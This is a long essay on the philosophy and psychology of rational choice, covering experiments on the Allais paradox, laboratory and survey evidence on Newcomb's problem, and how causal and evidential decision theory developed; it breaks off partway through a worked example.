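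The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks normative theory should come from philosophical argument alone, because a standard adjusted to fit behaviour can't show where behaviour goes wrong. His worry applies less to evidence about which principles people endorse on reflection, since they can endorse a principle and still break it regularly.

### Savage changes his mind

Leonard Savage broke one of his own axioms over lunch. He was in Paris in May 1952 to present his theory at a symposium, and Maurice Allais asked him to choose between gambles like those in the Allais table. Savage later retold the problem with prizes in US dollars, $500,000 and $2.5 million. In those terms, he preferred D, the sure $500,000, to C, and A to B, which violates the sure-thing principle. In his 1954 book he described how he had reconsidered:

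1. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.
2. If one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, it would not matter which gamble he had picked from either pair.
3. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million.
4. He would not, so he should prefer D to C and also B to A.

Leonard Savage reversed his preference between two of the gambles in the Allais paradox and concluded that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

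Noticing the conflict was not enough to settle what he should change, since he could have kept A and switched from D to C, or given up the axiom. Dietrich and colleagues argue that his reasoning was a sound way to come to satisfy the axiom, because he applied the sure-thing principle directly and did not start from a belief about what rationality requires.

Allais would have objected to the second step because he held that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. Tickets 12 to 100 help make the prize certain under D but not under B. Savage's reflection shows that someone who finds the sure-thing principle compelling can bring his preferences into line with it, but it gives others little reason to accept the principle.

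### Giving people the arguments

Kenneth MacCrimmon put similar choices to 38 business people in a study published in 1968. After choosing, they read two prepared answers that supposedly came from other subjects, one defending the choices that fit the axiom and the other appealing to the value of certainty. They wrote down which answer they preferred and why. After two more rounds MacCrimmon interviewed them, and by then they had moved towards the axiom. However, an interviewer who means only to check people's understanding may end up persuading them. MacCrimmon also did not report how many finished with choices that matched their stated reasons.

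Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with another round of choices in their 1974 study. Each of their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices, read an argument against them, and chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have. In a further experiment, other subjects rated both arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices mostly followed expected utility theory.

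MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979. On one set of problems, 10 of their 19 subjects always chose in line with expected utility theory, yet on average those ten rated a rule favouring certainty higher than the theory's own rules. This makes it hard to say which rules such people endorse.

A recent experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's main test with 147 subjects and real payments. Before reading anything, 60 subjects (41%) broke the sure-thing principle. These 60 then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them complied when they chose again. The other 87 had complied at first and read Allais's argument, after which 31 switched to the Allais pattern and 2 broke the principle in the opposite direction. In total, 61 subjects broke the principle after reading, compared with 60 before.

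The mix of violations did change. At first they were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, which nobody defends, but afterwards 50 of the 61 fit the Allais pattern. Reflection seems to have removed many haphazard violations and increased the number that people could give a reason for. This is good evidence that many Allais choices are not slips, although each subject heard only one side of the argument.

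### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) report the strongest evidence on Savage's side. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy. If a participant selected a rule, the experimenters might later use it to choose a lottery for her, with prizes of up to $30, so she had a financial reason to answer honestly. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries in each rule, because the rules had to apply to any lotteries.

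Of the subjects, 83% selected Independence and 14% selected its deliberately unappealing opposite, which requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to reverse that preference once both are mixed with a third. Yet 75% of those who selected Independence later broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In a shorter online version with 500 people, 75% selected Independence and 25% selected its opposite.

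| Rule selected and broken | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases people changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

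When people's choices conflicted with one of the six axioms in the laboratory, they changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but warn against generalising too far. The evidence is weaker for Independence, because people online changed their choices to match its absurd opposite just as often as to match Independence itself. Some of them were evidently following whatever rule they had selected rather than recognising an error.

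Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online subjects a cognitive reflection test, in which the tempting answers are wrong. Among subjects who had broken Independence, below-average scorers changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%, while above-average scorers changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. These are only correlations, but they fit poorly with the view that careful thought leads people to Independence.

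Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, allowing for several observations per subject. People revised their choices to fit an axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite in only two cases, Transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks *p* from *p*, *q* and *r* to pick *p* when *r* is unavailable too. Bayle and colleagues then tested this second axiom in a new experiment with 451 people and confirmed the original pattern, with smaller effects.

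They found no such evidence for Independence. Few people in the laboratory had both selected and broken its opposite, so this result does not show that people reject Independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures of lotteries are hard to follow, so people may not see that they have broken them even when told. Tiredness may also matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up and 40% the last time, though that difference could be due to chance.

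### How the framing affects the answer

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design exaggerated the axioms' appeal. A sensible rule seems more appealing when shown beside a silly one, and coloured circles make it harder to see why someone might break the sensible rule. Only people who had selected a rule and then broken it could revise.

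Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit all the relevant choices. They also displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see which prizes went together. One pair was:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better by stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each amount. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries but prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 subjects chose the second.

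With these changes, the share of people who selected an axiom ranged from about 40% to above 80%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject later revised her choices to satisfy the axiom and endorsed it, and as intentional if she kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could also classify about half of the subjects. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% did so intentionally at least once.

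The closest they came to testing Independence in full was testing branch independence, the part of it that the Allais choices violate. Branch independence requires that replacing a prize that two lotteries share with some other shared prize not change anyone's preference between them. Intentional violations of this axiom outnumbered mistakes in their experiment. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's earlier laboratory experiment, by contrast, people changed their choices in 55% of conflicts with branch independence and never dropped the axiom, though there were only 22 such conflicts.

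Framing could plausibly explain much of this disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck's circles draw attention to the form of a rule, while Herweg and colleagues' tables draw attention to regret. Herweg and colleagues also picked their lotteries because they were known to provoke violations. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used another presentation, confronting people with inconsistencies among their own hypothetical choices. Herweg and colleagues report that people in that study tended to revise towards Independence when they saw a simple lottery and its multi-stage equivalent together.

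No presentation is neutral, but some leave people better informed. A person who has approved a rule about coloured circles hasn't seen the cases in which following it would mean giving up something she cares about. Her approval seems to deserve less weight than her decision after seeing such a case and the best argument on each side. By that test, support for Independence is divided. Enough people keep their Allais choices after hearing Savage's argument to refute the old claim that any reasonable person would correct them.

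By Gilboa's definition, the people who keep violating Independence are rational to choose as they do, and Savage was rational to change his choice. Anyone who thinks Independence binds everybody must say that these people are still mistaken, and counting them cannot establish that. The stakes also differed greatly from those in Allais's original problem, which involved life-changing sums. Nobody in these experiments stood to lose a guaranteed fortune.

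### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Psychologists have also tested whether people choose acts that are merely good news. In a 1984 study by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, 38 students held an arm in painfully cold water, exercised, and then held it in the water again. Before the second trial, they were told that a change in tolerance after exercise indicated their type of heart and therefore how long they would live. Some were told that greater tolerance indicated the healthier type, and others that lower tolerance did. Tolerance shifted in the "healthy" direction for 27 of the 38, though only 9 admitted to trying to shift it. The students could not change their type of heart by enduring the cold for more or less time, so shifting their tolerance resembles refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

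Eldar Shafir and Tversky reported a version of Newcomb's problem in 1992. They told 40 students that a computer program had used their play in earlier games to predict whether they would take one box or two. One box held $20 and the other $250 or nothing. Of the students, 65% took one box. In the same paper, students played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes after learning what the other player had done:

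- Told that the other had defected: 3% cooperated.
- Told that the other had cooperated: 16% cooperated.
- Told nothing: 37% cooperated.

When Shu Li and John Taplin repeated the comparison in 2002, the shares were 17%, 34% and 40%, so ignorance made much less difference.

An evidentialist could take the original pattern as support, because a player's own move may be evidence about the other's move, but only until she learns what the other did. Shafir and Tversky thought instead that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through what they would do in each case. The percentages fit both explanations. Neither the 1984 study nor the 1992 one gave people the arguments for each option and then let them revise their choices, so neither is better evidence about what is rational than the first round of an Allais experiment.

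### Could anyone build a real Newcomb problem?

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, but the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that an experimenter could create it with present technology by using statistical patterns in people's choices. The predictor only needs to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, which with the usual prizes means more than 50.05% accurate.

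By a rough calculation, it would take about four million trials to distinguish a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time from a coin toss, because the margin of error shrinks slowly as trials are added. If the predictor were right 60% of the time, about a hundred trials would be enough. The prizes could be smaller, since the threshold depends only on their ratio. Prizes of $1 and $1,000 would keep the threshold at 50.05%, but each participant would still cost the experimenter about $500.

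Other conditions are harder to meet. The predictor must be about equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both. If 70% of participants take one box, a predictor who always forecasts one-boxing is right 70% of the time, but the opaque box is then always full, so nobody's choice is evidence about what it contains. Participants must also have ample time to think after the boxes are filled and be free to change their minds, and the experimenter must not exclude everyone who is inclined to think carefully.

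The most delicate condition is that participants must have good reason to trust the stated accuracy, but know nothing else that affects how likely they think the prediction is to be right, given their choice. If a participant knows that the predictor relies on age, for example, she is like a player in Wells's Bluecomb who knows her own eye colour, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal relaxes the condition slightly by letting the probabilities vary within a narrow range, and describes set-ups that differ in how much participants know about the prediction method. He expects that practical, ethical and financial obstacles will prevent anyone from running them.

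Neal hopes it will be "clear to everyone" that one should take both boxes in these realistic cases. This is still a judgment about a case, but a better one than most, because the reader doesn't have to imagine a mysterious predictor. A one-boxer can still point out that if the predictor is right 60% of the time and the prizes are the usual ones, people who take one box average $600,000 and people who take both average $401,000.

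Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is itself conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the real box to be filled or left empty, so CDT also recommends taking one box. On this view, CDT gives the right answer when the predictor is realistic, and it agrees with evidential decision theory when the predictor is nearly perfect. Evidentialists will accept the second claim more readily than the first.

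Even a flawless experiment would not settle the dispute. As Wells remarked, the average winnings follow from the description of the case. The experiment would therefore only confirm averages that evidentialists and causalists already accept.

The experiment would be more informative if it used Slovic and Tversky's design. Once the boxes were filled, participants could make a provisional choice, read the best argument against it and choose again. If nearly all of them settled on the same choice, that agreement would give the choice some support under the bridge principle. But the predictor would have to foresee the final choice, and therefore how each participant would respond to the argument.

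## Agreement among experts

Someone who can't assess the arguments about Newcomb's problem might ask what most specialists think, as she would about a new drug. Their opinion is evidence only given the bridge principle that people who have studied a question about rational choice are more likely to get it right than wrong. How much their agreement counts also depends on how independently they formed their opinions.

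### The PhilPapers surveys

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed their profession twice through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Their full question on this topic, as given in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, is "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept or lean towards either answer, say that they were undecided or that there is no fact of the matter, or skip the question.

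In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 931 faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments were asked about Newcomb's problem. Of these, 292 (31%) favoured taking two boxes and 198 (21%) favoured taking one. The other 441 (47%) chose neither, often because they did not know the problem well enough.

For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* leaves out the 714 who skipped this question or were not familiar enough with the problem. Among the remaining 1,071, 39% favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. (A few people gave more than one.)

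Opinion on Newcomb's problem barely moved between the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. When PhilPapers uses similar departments in both years and counts only people who endorsed a single answer, two-boxers go from 31.4% to 31.2% and one-boxers from 21.3% to 20.1%. PhilPapers warns against comparing the two sets of results directly. Both camps seem to have grown in that comparison, but only because the 2009 percentages include people who did not know the problem and the 2020 percentages don't.

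The response rate was 23%, so the people who answered may not be typical. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers for gender and specialism, the share of two-boxers among those who took a side fell from 56% to 55%. They could not correct for differences they had no data on, such as a taste for puzzles like this one.

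Decision theorists lean much further towards two boxes. In 2009, 19 of 31 favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. In 2020, about 35 of 48 favoured two boxes (73%) and about 10 favoured one (21%). None of the 100 questions in the 2020 survey, the most recent that PhilPapers lists, is about whether one ought to maximise expected utility, so the surveys bear only on the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

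### What an answer reveals

The question leaves out the prizes and the predictor's accuracy. It also doesn't specify whether it is about what one ought to do or what one would do, although other questions in the same survey do. The trolley problem is followed by "what ought one do?" and the experience machine by "would you enter?"

These omissions matter because someone can favour one-boxing without accepting EDT. Suppose a philosopher is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and weights the difference in expected value between the two choices under each theory by her confidence in that theory. With the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is $979,000 better under EDT, and two-boxing is $1,000 better under CDT. The weighted differences are 0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790 in favour of one-boxing and 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 in favour of two-boxing, so she takes one box. If the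 opaque box could hold only $1,500, one-boxing would be $470 better under EDT, and she would take both boxes unless her confidence in EDT was above 68%.

Votes for two boxes are also not all for the same theory. Wedgwood's and Gallow's theories recommend two-boxing, as orthodox CDT does, but disagree with it about other cases. A respondent who thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works has no obvious option to choose. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that their answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

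### Students, the public and LessWrong

Nozick conducted the first poll on Newcomb's problem. Almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but his friends and students divided almost evenly over what it was, according to a report by Nozick that Spencer quotes in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book of the same name. In most polls of people outside academic philosophy, more people chose one box than two, and the largest polls came closest to an even split.

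A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, compares the 2009 results with those of a 2012 survey of the forum's readers. The table adds the 2020 figures. Its last column leaves out respondents who did not choose a side.

| Group | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 35 | 40 | 47% |
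| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 292 | 198 | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2020 | 418 | 334 | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 78 | 726 | 10% |

Some of these groups are small, so chance could easily produce the undergraduates' split even if undergraduates as a whole were evenly divided, and the rise from 70% to 78% among decision theorists even if their opinions had not changed. But chance can't explain the gap between decision theorists and LessWrong readers. In a separate poll on the forum, 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in one-boxing, and most were at least 99% confident.

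If there is a right answer, at least one of these communities is therefore badly wrong. Each has thought about the problem far more than the general public has, so neither long study nor near-unanimity guarantees that a group is reliable.

### How many independent opinions?

Suppose a newcomer starts out thinking that one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely to be right. She assumes that each decision theorist has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each vote for two boxes then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for one box divides them by 1.5. With 35 votes to 10, the odds are

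1.5<sup>35 − 10</sup> = 1.5<sup>25</sup> ≈ 25,000 to 1

But if the decision theorists learned from the same teachers and read the same papers, many of their opinions are not independent. If they amount to only five independent opinions, split 4 to 1, the odds in favor of two-boxing are 1.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.4 to 1. The newcomer should then be about 77% confident in two-boxing, rather than almost certain as in the first calculation.

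It doesn't take much dependence to have this effect. By a standard formula in statistics, the average of *n* opinions with a correlation of ρ between each pair is about as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 45 opinions and a correlation of 0.18, that is about five. Polling 1,000 decision theorists with the same correlation would raise it only to 5.5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but 0.18 does not seem high for people who share a training and a literature.

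The 60% chance that each specialist is right is also an assumption. At 50% the votes would provide no evidence, and at 40% the same split would favour one-boxing by 25,000 to 1. We can't estimate this figure from the votes alone. If 78% of specialists agree, each may have a 78% chance of being right, but the same split would be just as likely if each had a 78% chance of being wrong.

### Expertise or selection

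The share of people who two-box in Newcomb's problem rises with training, from undergraduates to faculty to decision theorists. A two-boxer would naturally conclude that people who study the problem come to see that their choice can't affect what is in the box. One-boxing would then be a beginner's mistake, like thinking a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails.

The same figures could arise without anybody learning anything. Imagine 1,000 students who split evenly on Newcomb's problem and never change their minds. If 7% of the two-boxers and 2% of the one-boxers specialise in decision theory, the profession will contain 35 two-boxers and 10 one-boxers. The two-boxers might like the field more because its best-known theories support their choice, or they might find it easier to get supervisors and jobs.

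Selection of this kind probably explains the same survey's result on whether God exists. Among philosophers who took a side, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few people would conclude that studying the arguments converted most of these theists, since believers have an obvious reason to enter the field. The gap on Newcomb's problem is smaller. Among those who took a side, 23% of decision theorists chose one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data don't show whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise.

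Training can also change people's views without improving them. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* is by a one-boxer who took the faculty's leaning as a reason to re-examine his own view. He points out that almost every post about decision theory on LessWrong had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. The first commenter attributes the forum's opinion to Eliezer Yudkowsky's forceful arguments. If 726 people took their view largely from him, their votes provide little more evidence than his alone.

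A two-boxer who discounts the forum's votes on these grounds should apply the same test to her colleagues, many of whom learned the problem from Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce. However, evidentialists publish in the same journals as causal decision theorists, so a student in the field is likely to meet both sides. That is a reason to discount academics' votes less than the forum's, but it is hard to say how much less.

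Two-boxing also correlates with other opinions. In the 2009 survey, two-boxers were somewhat more likely to be atheists and physicalists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that one-boxers were at least as numerous as two-boxers in only 17 of the groups defined by answers to other questions, including communitarians in political philosophy (84 to 67) and virtue ethicists (112 to 100). Clear thinkers may tend to reach all the majority opinions, or people may absorb them together from a philosophical culture. The links are weak. The correlation between two-boxing and atheism was 0.125, so one opinion accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

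Better data could separate some of these explanations. The closest the surveys offer is the responses of people who answered in both 2009 and 2020. Among them, two-boxers went from 35.0% to 33.5%, and one-boxers from 23.1% to 21.7%. Established philosophers as a group did not drift towards two-boxing, but most of them had finished their training long before 2009. A more useful study would poll students before their first course in decision theory and again years later, including those who left the subject. It could also randomly assign them to read different literatures first. The LessWrong post's author guesses that reading about programs that exchange code would move new graduate students towards one-boxing, though not nearly as far as LessWrong's readers.

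If students moved towards two-boxing whichever literature they read first, that would count against both selection and one-sided teaching as explanations of the experts' agreement. A one-boxer could still argue that the best-known arguments mislead people, but she would have to explain why the arguments for one-boxing had so little effect.

### Experts without a track record

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only if the experts work in a regular environment and get enough feedback to learn its regularities. Chess players meet both conditions. Decision theorists get good feedback on their proofs, but nothing comparable on whether two-boxing is rational.

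The obvious feedback would be money, but whether winnings indicate rationality is part of the dispute. *Newcomb University* illustrates this with a joke in which children, animals and freshmen keep their fingers out of peculiar electrical outlets, and only the experts in avoiding shocks get shocked. A causalist will deny that the shocks discredit the experts.

When experts have no track record, we can still check whether their verdicts are stable. Philosophers' verdicts on the trolley problem change with the order of the questions. In the 2020 survey, the share who would switch the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already answered a question about pushing a man off a footbridge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had earlier found similar effects among professional philosophers, and neither expertise nor time to reflect removed them. Bourget and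 Chalmers checked every pair of questions in the survey and found no effect nearly as strong in any pair that included Newcomb's problem. Philosophers' opinions on Newcomb's problem therefore seem more settled than their opinions on the trolley problem, though they could still be wrong.

### Disagreement between peers

Specialists face a version of the newcomer's problem, because each knows capable people who disagree. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Bourget and Chalmers considered asking in the 2020 survey what someone who has assessed the evidence correctly should do when a peer disagrees, but they left the question out. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020) lists three possible answers: give both opinions equal weight, move part of the way toward the peer's, or keep one's own opinion.

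Suppose a one-boxer and a two-boxer are each 90% confident in their own view and regard each other as peers. If they give both opinions equal weight, each should drop to 50%. Either could avoid this by denying that the other is a peer, but doing so because the other takes the wrong number of boxes assumes the point in dispute. Ahmed and Joyce know the same literature and have both written books on the subject, and it is hard to see what neutral reason either could give for trusting himself more. Near-certainty on either side, like the 99% confidence of the LessWrong readers, therefore seems unjustified.

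More specialists favour two-boxing than one-boxing, so giving each specialist's opinion equal weight would favour two-boxing. But if many two-boxers were persuaded by the same few arguments, this would count those arguments repeatedly. A reader who has worked through the case for causal dominance has already considered much of what persuaded them, so their opinions give her further evidence only to the extent that they judge the arguments better than she does.

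## What has been achieved since the 1970s

Philosophers surveyed in 2020 were almost exactly as divided over Newcomb's problem as those surveyed in 2009. If progress means agreement on the right answer, philosophers made none in those years. David Chalmers, who helped run the surveys, uses a similar measure in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), where he compares how far philosophy, mathematics and the natural sciences have converged on the truth about their big questions. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

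Chalmers accepts that there are other kinds of progress. Philosophers do converge on smaller claims, especially negative ones, and they come to understand the reasons for and against the larger ones. But an argument seldom destroys a major view. Its defenders find a premise they can deny at little cost, drop the crude version of their view and keep a refined one, so that positions disappear only "in small fragments at a time". This suggests four measures for decision theory:

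- Convergence: more specialists than before accept the same answer.
- Elimination: a position or argument has lost nearly all its defenders.
- Precision: people can state a position exactly enough to work out what it implies in new cases.
- Common theorems: someone has proved a result that every side must accept.

The philosophical significance of theorems is easy to overrate. Chalmers points out that drawing a philosophical conclusion from a theorem requires a bridge principle, which is often about as controversial as the conclusion.

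### How causal decision theory took shape

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a conflict between two standard principles, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. They conflict if one calculates expected utility with probabilities conditional on the act, as Jeffrey did in 1965. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker suggested avoiding the conflict by using the probability of a conditional instead.

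*Causal decision theories*, a page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference between EDT and CDT with two sentences. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did", because somebody certainly shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is much more doubtful, since it suggests that a second gunman was waiting. EDT evaluates acts with the first kind of "if" and CDT with the second.

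Gibbard and Harper worked out Stalnaker's idea in 1978, but their version assumed that there is always a fact about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin. It may not be true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities of the two conditionals don't add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided this in 1980 by separating the factors *K* that an agent cannot influence, such as the coin's bias, from the factors *C* that she may influence, such as how it lands:

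EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × Σ P(*C* | *K* and *A*) × U(*C* and *K* and *A*)

Lewis's 1981 version works in much the same way. Lewis also noticed that a causalist can get the wrong answer by dividing up the possibilities badly. Suppose she describes Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and gives the first a probability of 99% whichever act she considers. One-boxing then comes out at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, the same values EDT gives. She has wrongly treated the accuracy of the prediction as independent of her act. Since the contents of the box are fixed, changing her act would turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

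Lewis dealt with this by allowing only states that specify what does and does not depend on the act. Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce later found formulas that give the same result however one divides up the possibilities (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out). This problem, at least, looks solved, though only causalists faced it.

### Changes to evidential decision theory

In the early 1980s, rather than defend one-boxing, Ellery Eells and Jeffrey tried to show that EDT recommends two-boxing. Eells extended the tickle defence from cravings to an agent's beliefs and desires in general, which he called a "metatickle". He assumed that whatever the predictor detected in a rational agent must affect her choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full given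 either act, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a decision theory should advise them too. Skyrms had a deeper objection, which Huttegger (2023) sets out in detail in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Let *q* be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. As she deliberates, *q* rises when two-boxing has the higher expected utility on EDT and falls when one-boxing does. Learning about her own attitudes narrows the gap between the probability that the box is full given one-boxing and the probability that it is full given two-boxing. In Skyrms's model, the gap closes completely only when she is certain what she will do.

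With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box as long as the gap exceeds 0.001. The gap is large for an undecided agent, so she leans towards one box. This narrows the gap, and her deliberation stops when it reaches 0.001. If the gap is, say, 3.92*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is her probability of taking both boxes, then it is 0.98 when *q* is one half. She stops when *q* is about 0.0003, almost certain to take one box. She would end up taking both only if she started out more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

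Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shares with Eells and Jeffrey, and describes plausible ways of deliberating that lead to two-boxing. He claims only a partial reconciliation, because evidential and causal decision theory can still disagree when an agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly, or when the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. The second exception seems to cover many of the usual stories about Newcomb's predictor.

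Jeffrey also proposed that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who has settled on it. One-boxing fails this, because an agent who has settled on it would still gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Two-boxing passes, so Jeffrey reached the causalists' answer within an evidential framework.

His proposal did what he designed it to do but failed in other cases. Wedgwood shows that neither act is ratifiable in the Psychopath Button, because whichever act Paul settles on, the other then looks better. Yet not pressing the button seems plainly rational. Sobel argued in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) that even ideally rational followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some Newcomb problems where neither option dominates. Hardly anyone now claims that metatickles make the two theories agree in every case,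 and the best-known recent evidentialist, Ahmed, defends one-boxing instead.

### Repairs to causal decision theory

Causalists had to revise their theory too, because of cases like Death in Damascus. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* compares several attempts. Ratifiable CDT permits an act only if it is ratifiable and maximises causal expected utility. A more permissive version also permits every act when none is ratifiable. In deliberational CDT, which Arntzenius and Joyce developed, the agent keeps adjusting her confidence that she will perform each act until her evaluation of the acts gives her no reason to adjust it further.

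Podgorski tests them on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus. The agent's friends and family live in Aleppo, so if she has to die she would much rather die there:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Death is almost certain to have predicted her choice. On EDT staying is therefore worth about 100 and leaving about 0, and staying does seem to be the only sensible choice. If she is confident to degree *s* that she will stay, CDT values staying at 1,100 − 1,000*s* and leaving at 1,000*s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.55. The next table adds the case in which she can pay a small fee for a coin that Death cannot predict, with the two cities equally good:

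| Theory | Asymmetric case | Coin for sale |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Stay | Buy the coin |
| Original CDT | Depends on *s* | Don't buy it |
| Ratifiable CDT | Nothing is permissible | Nothing is permissible |
| Permissive version | Everything is permissible | Everything is permissible |
| Deliberational CDT | Be 55% confident of staying | Be 50% confident of each city |

Deliberational CDT solves one problem. Under the original theory, a woman who thinks she is probably too lazy to leave Aleppo has a reason to ride to Damascus, which is absurd, since it is up to her whether she leaves. Under the revised theory, her initial guess about herself doesn't give her that reason. However, she wanted to know what to do, and the theory gives her a degree of confidence about what she will do. Joyce answers that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief. He adds that when two acts tie, she should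 "pick" one by a process that does not respond to utility.

In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow raises a difficulty for picking. An agent must drink from one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one he expected her to choose, and for a trivial sum she can let an unpredictable coin decide. If her options are left, right and the coin, Joyce's theory forbids paying. If her options are the coin and picking a vial later, it requires her to pay, because she has a 60% chance of dying if she picks and only a 50% chance if she uses the coin. Gallow, who calls himself a "lapsed causal decision theorist", can't see why the two choices should differ, since the picking happens after deliberation in both. I can't think of a reason that would persuade someone who doesn't already accept Joyce's theory, and the same goes for the related proposal by Arntzenius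 and David Wallace, on which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that this proposal often depends on miscalculated expected utilities, though he tentatively defends Joyce.

Other causalists have built new theories. Podgorski wants to keep two-boxing while getting the cases in the table right. His theory compares every pair of options, as in a tournament, and the overall results determine the winner. This is fairly easy with two options. With three or more, the pairwise results can form a cycle like the one in Briggs's comparison with voting, so the winner depends on how the theory combines them. Wedgwood's theory, which also compares options with one another, handles the Psychopath Button but, according to Briggs, gets other cases wrong.

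In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) goes further and gives up causal dominance in its general form, although he is convinced that one ought to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In his example, an agent points to a white box or a black box with either hand and receives what is in it, plus $5 if she uses her right hand. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to choose. The predictor scanned only the half of her brain that controls her right hand, so he is 90% accurate about right-handed choices and no better than chance about left-handed ones.

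- Right hand: 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15
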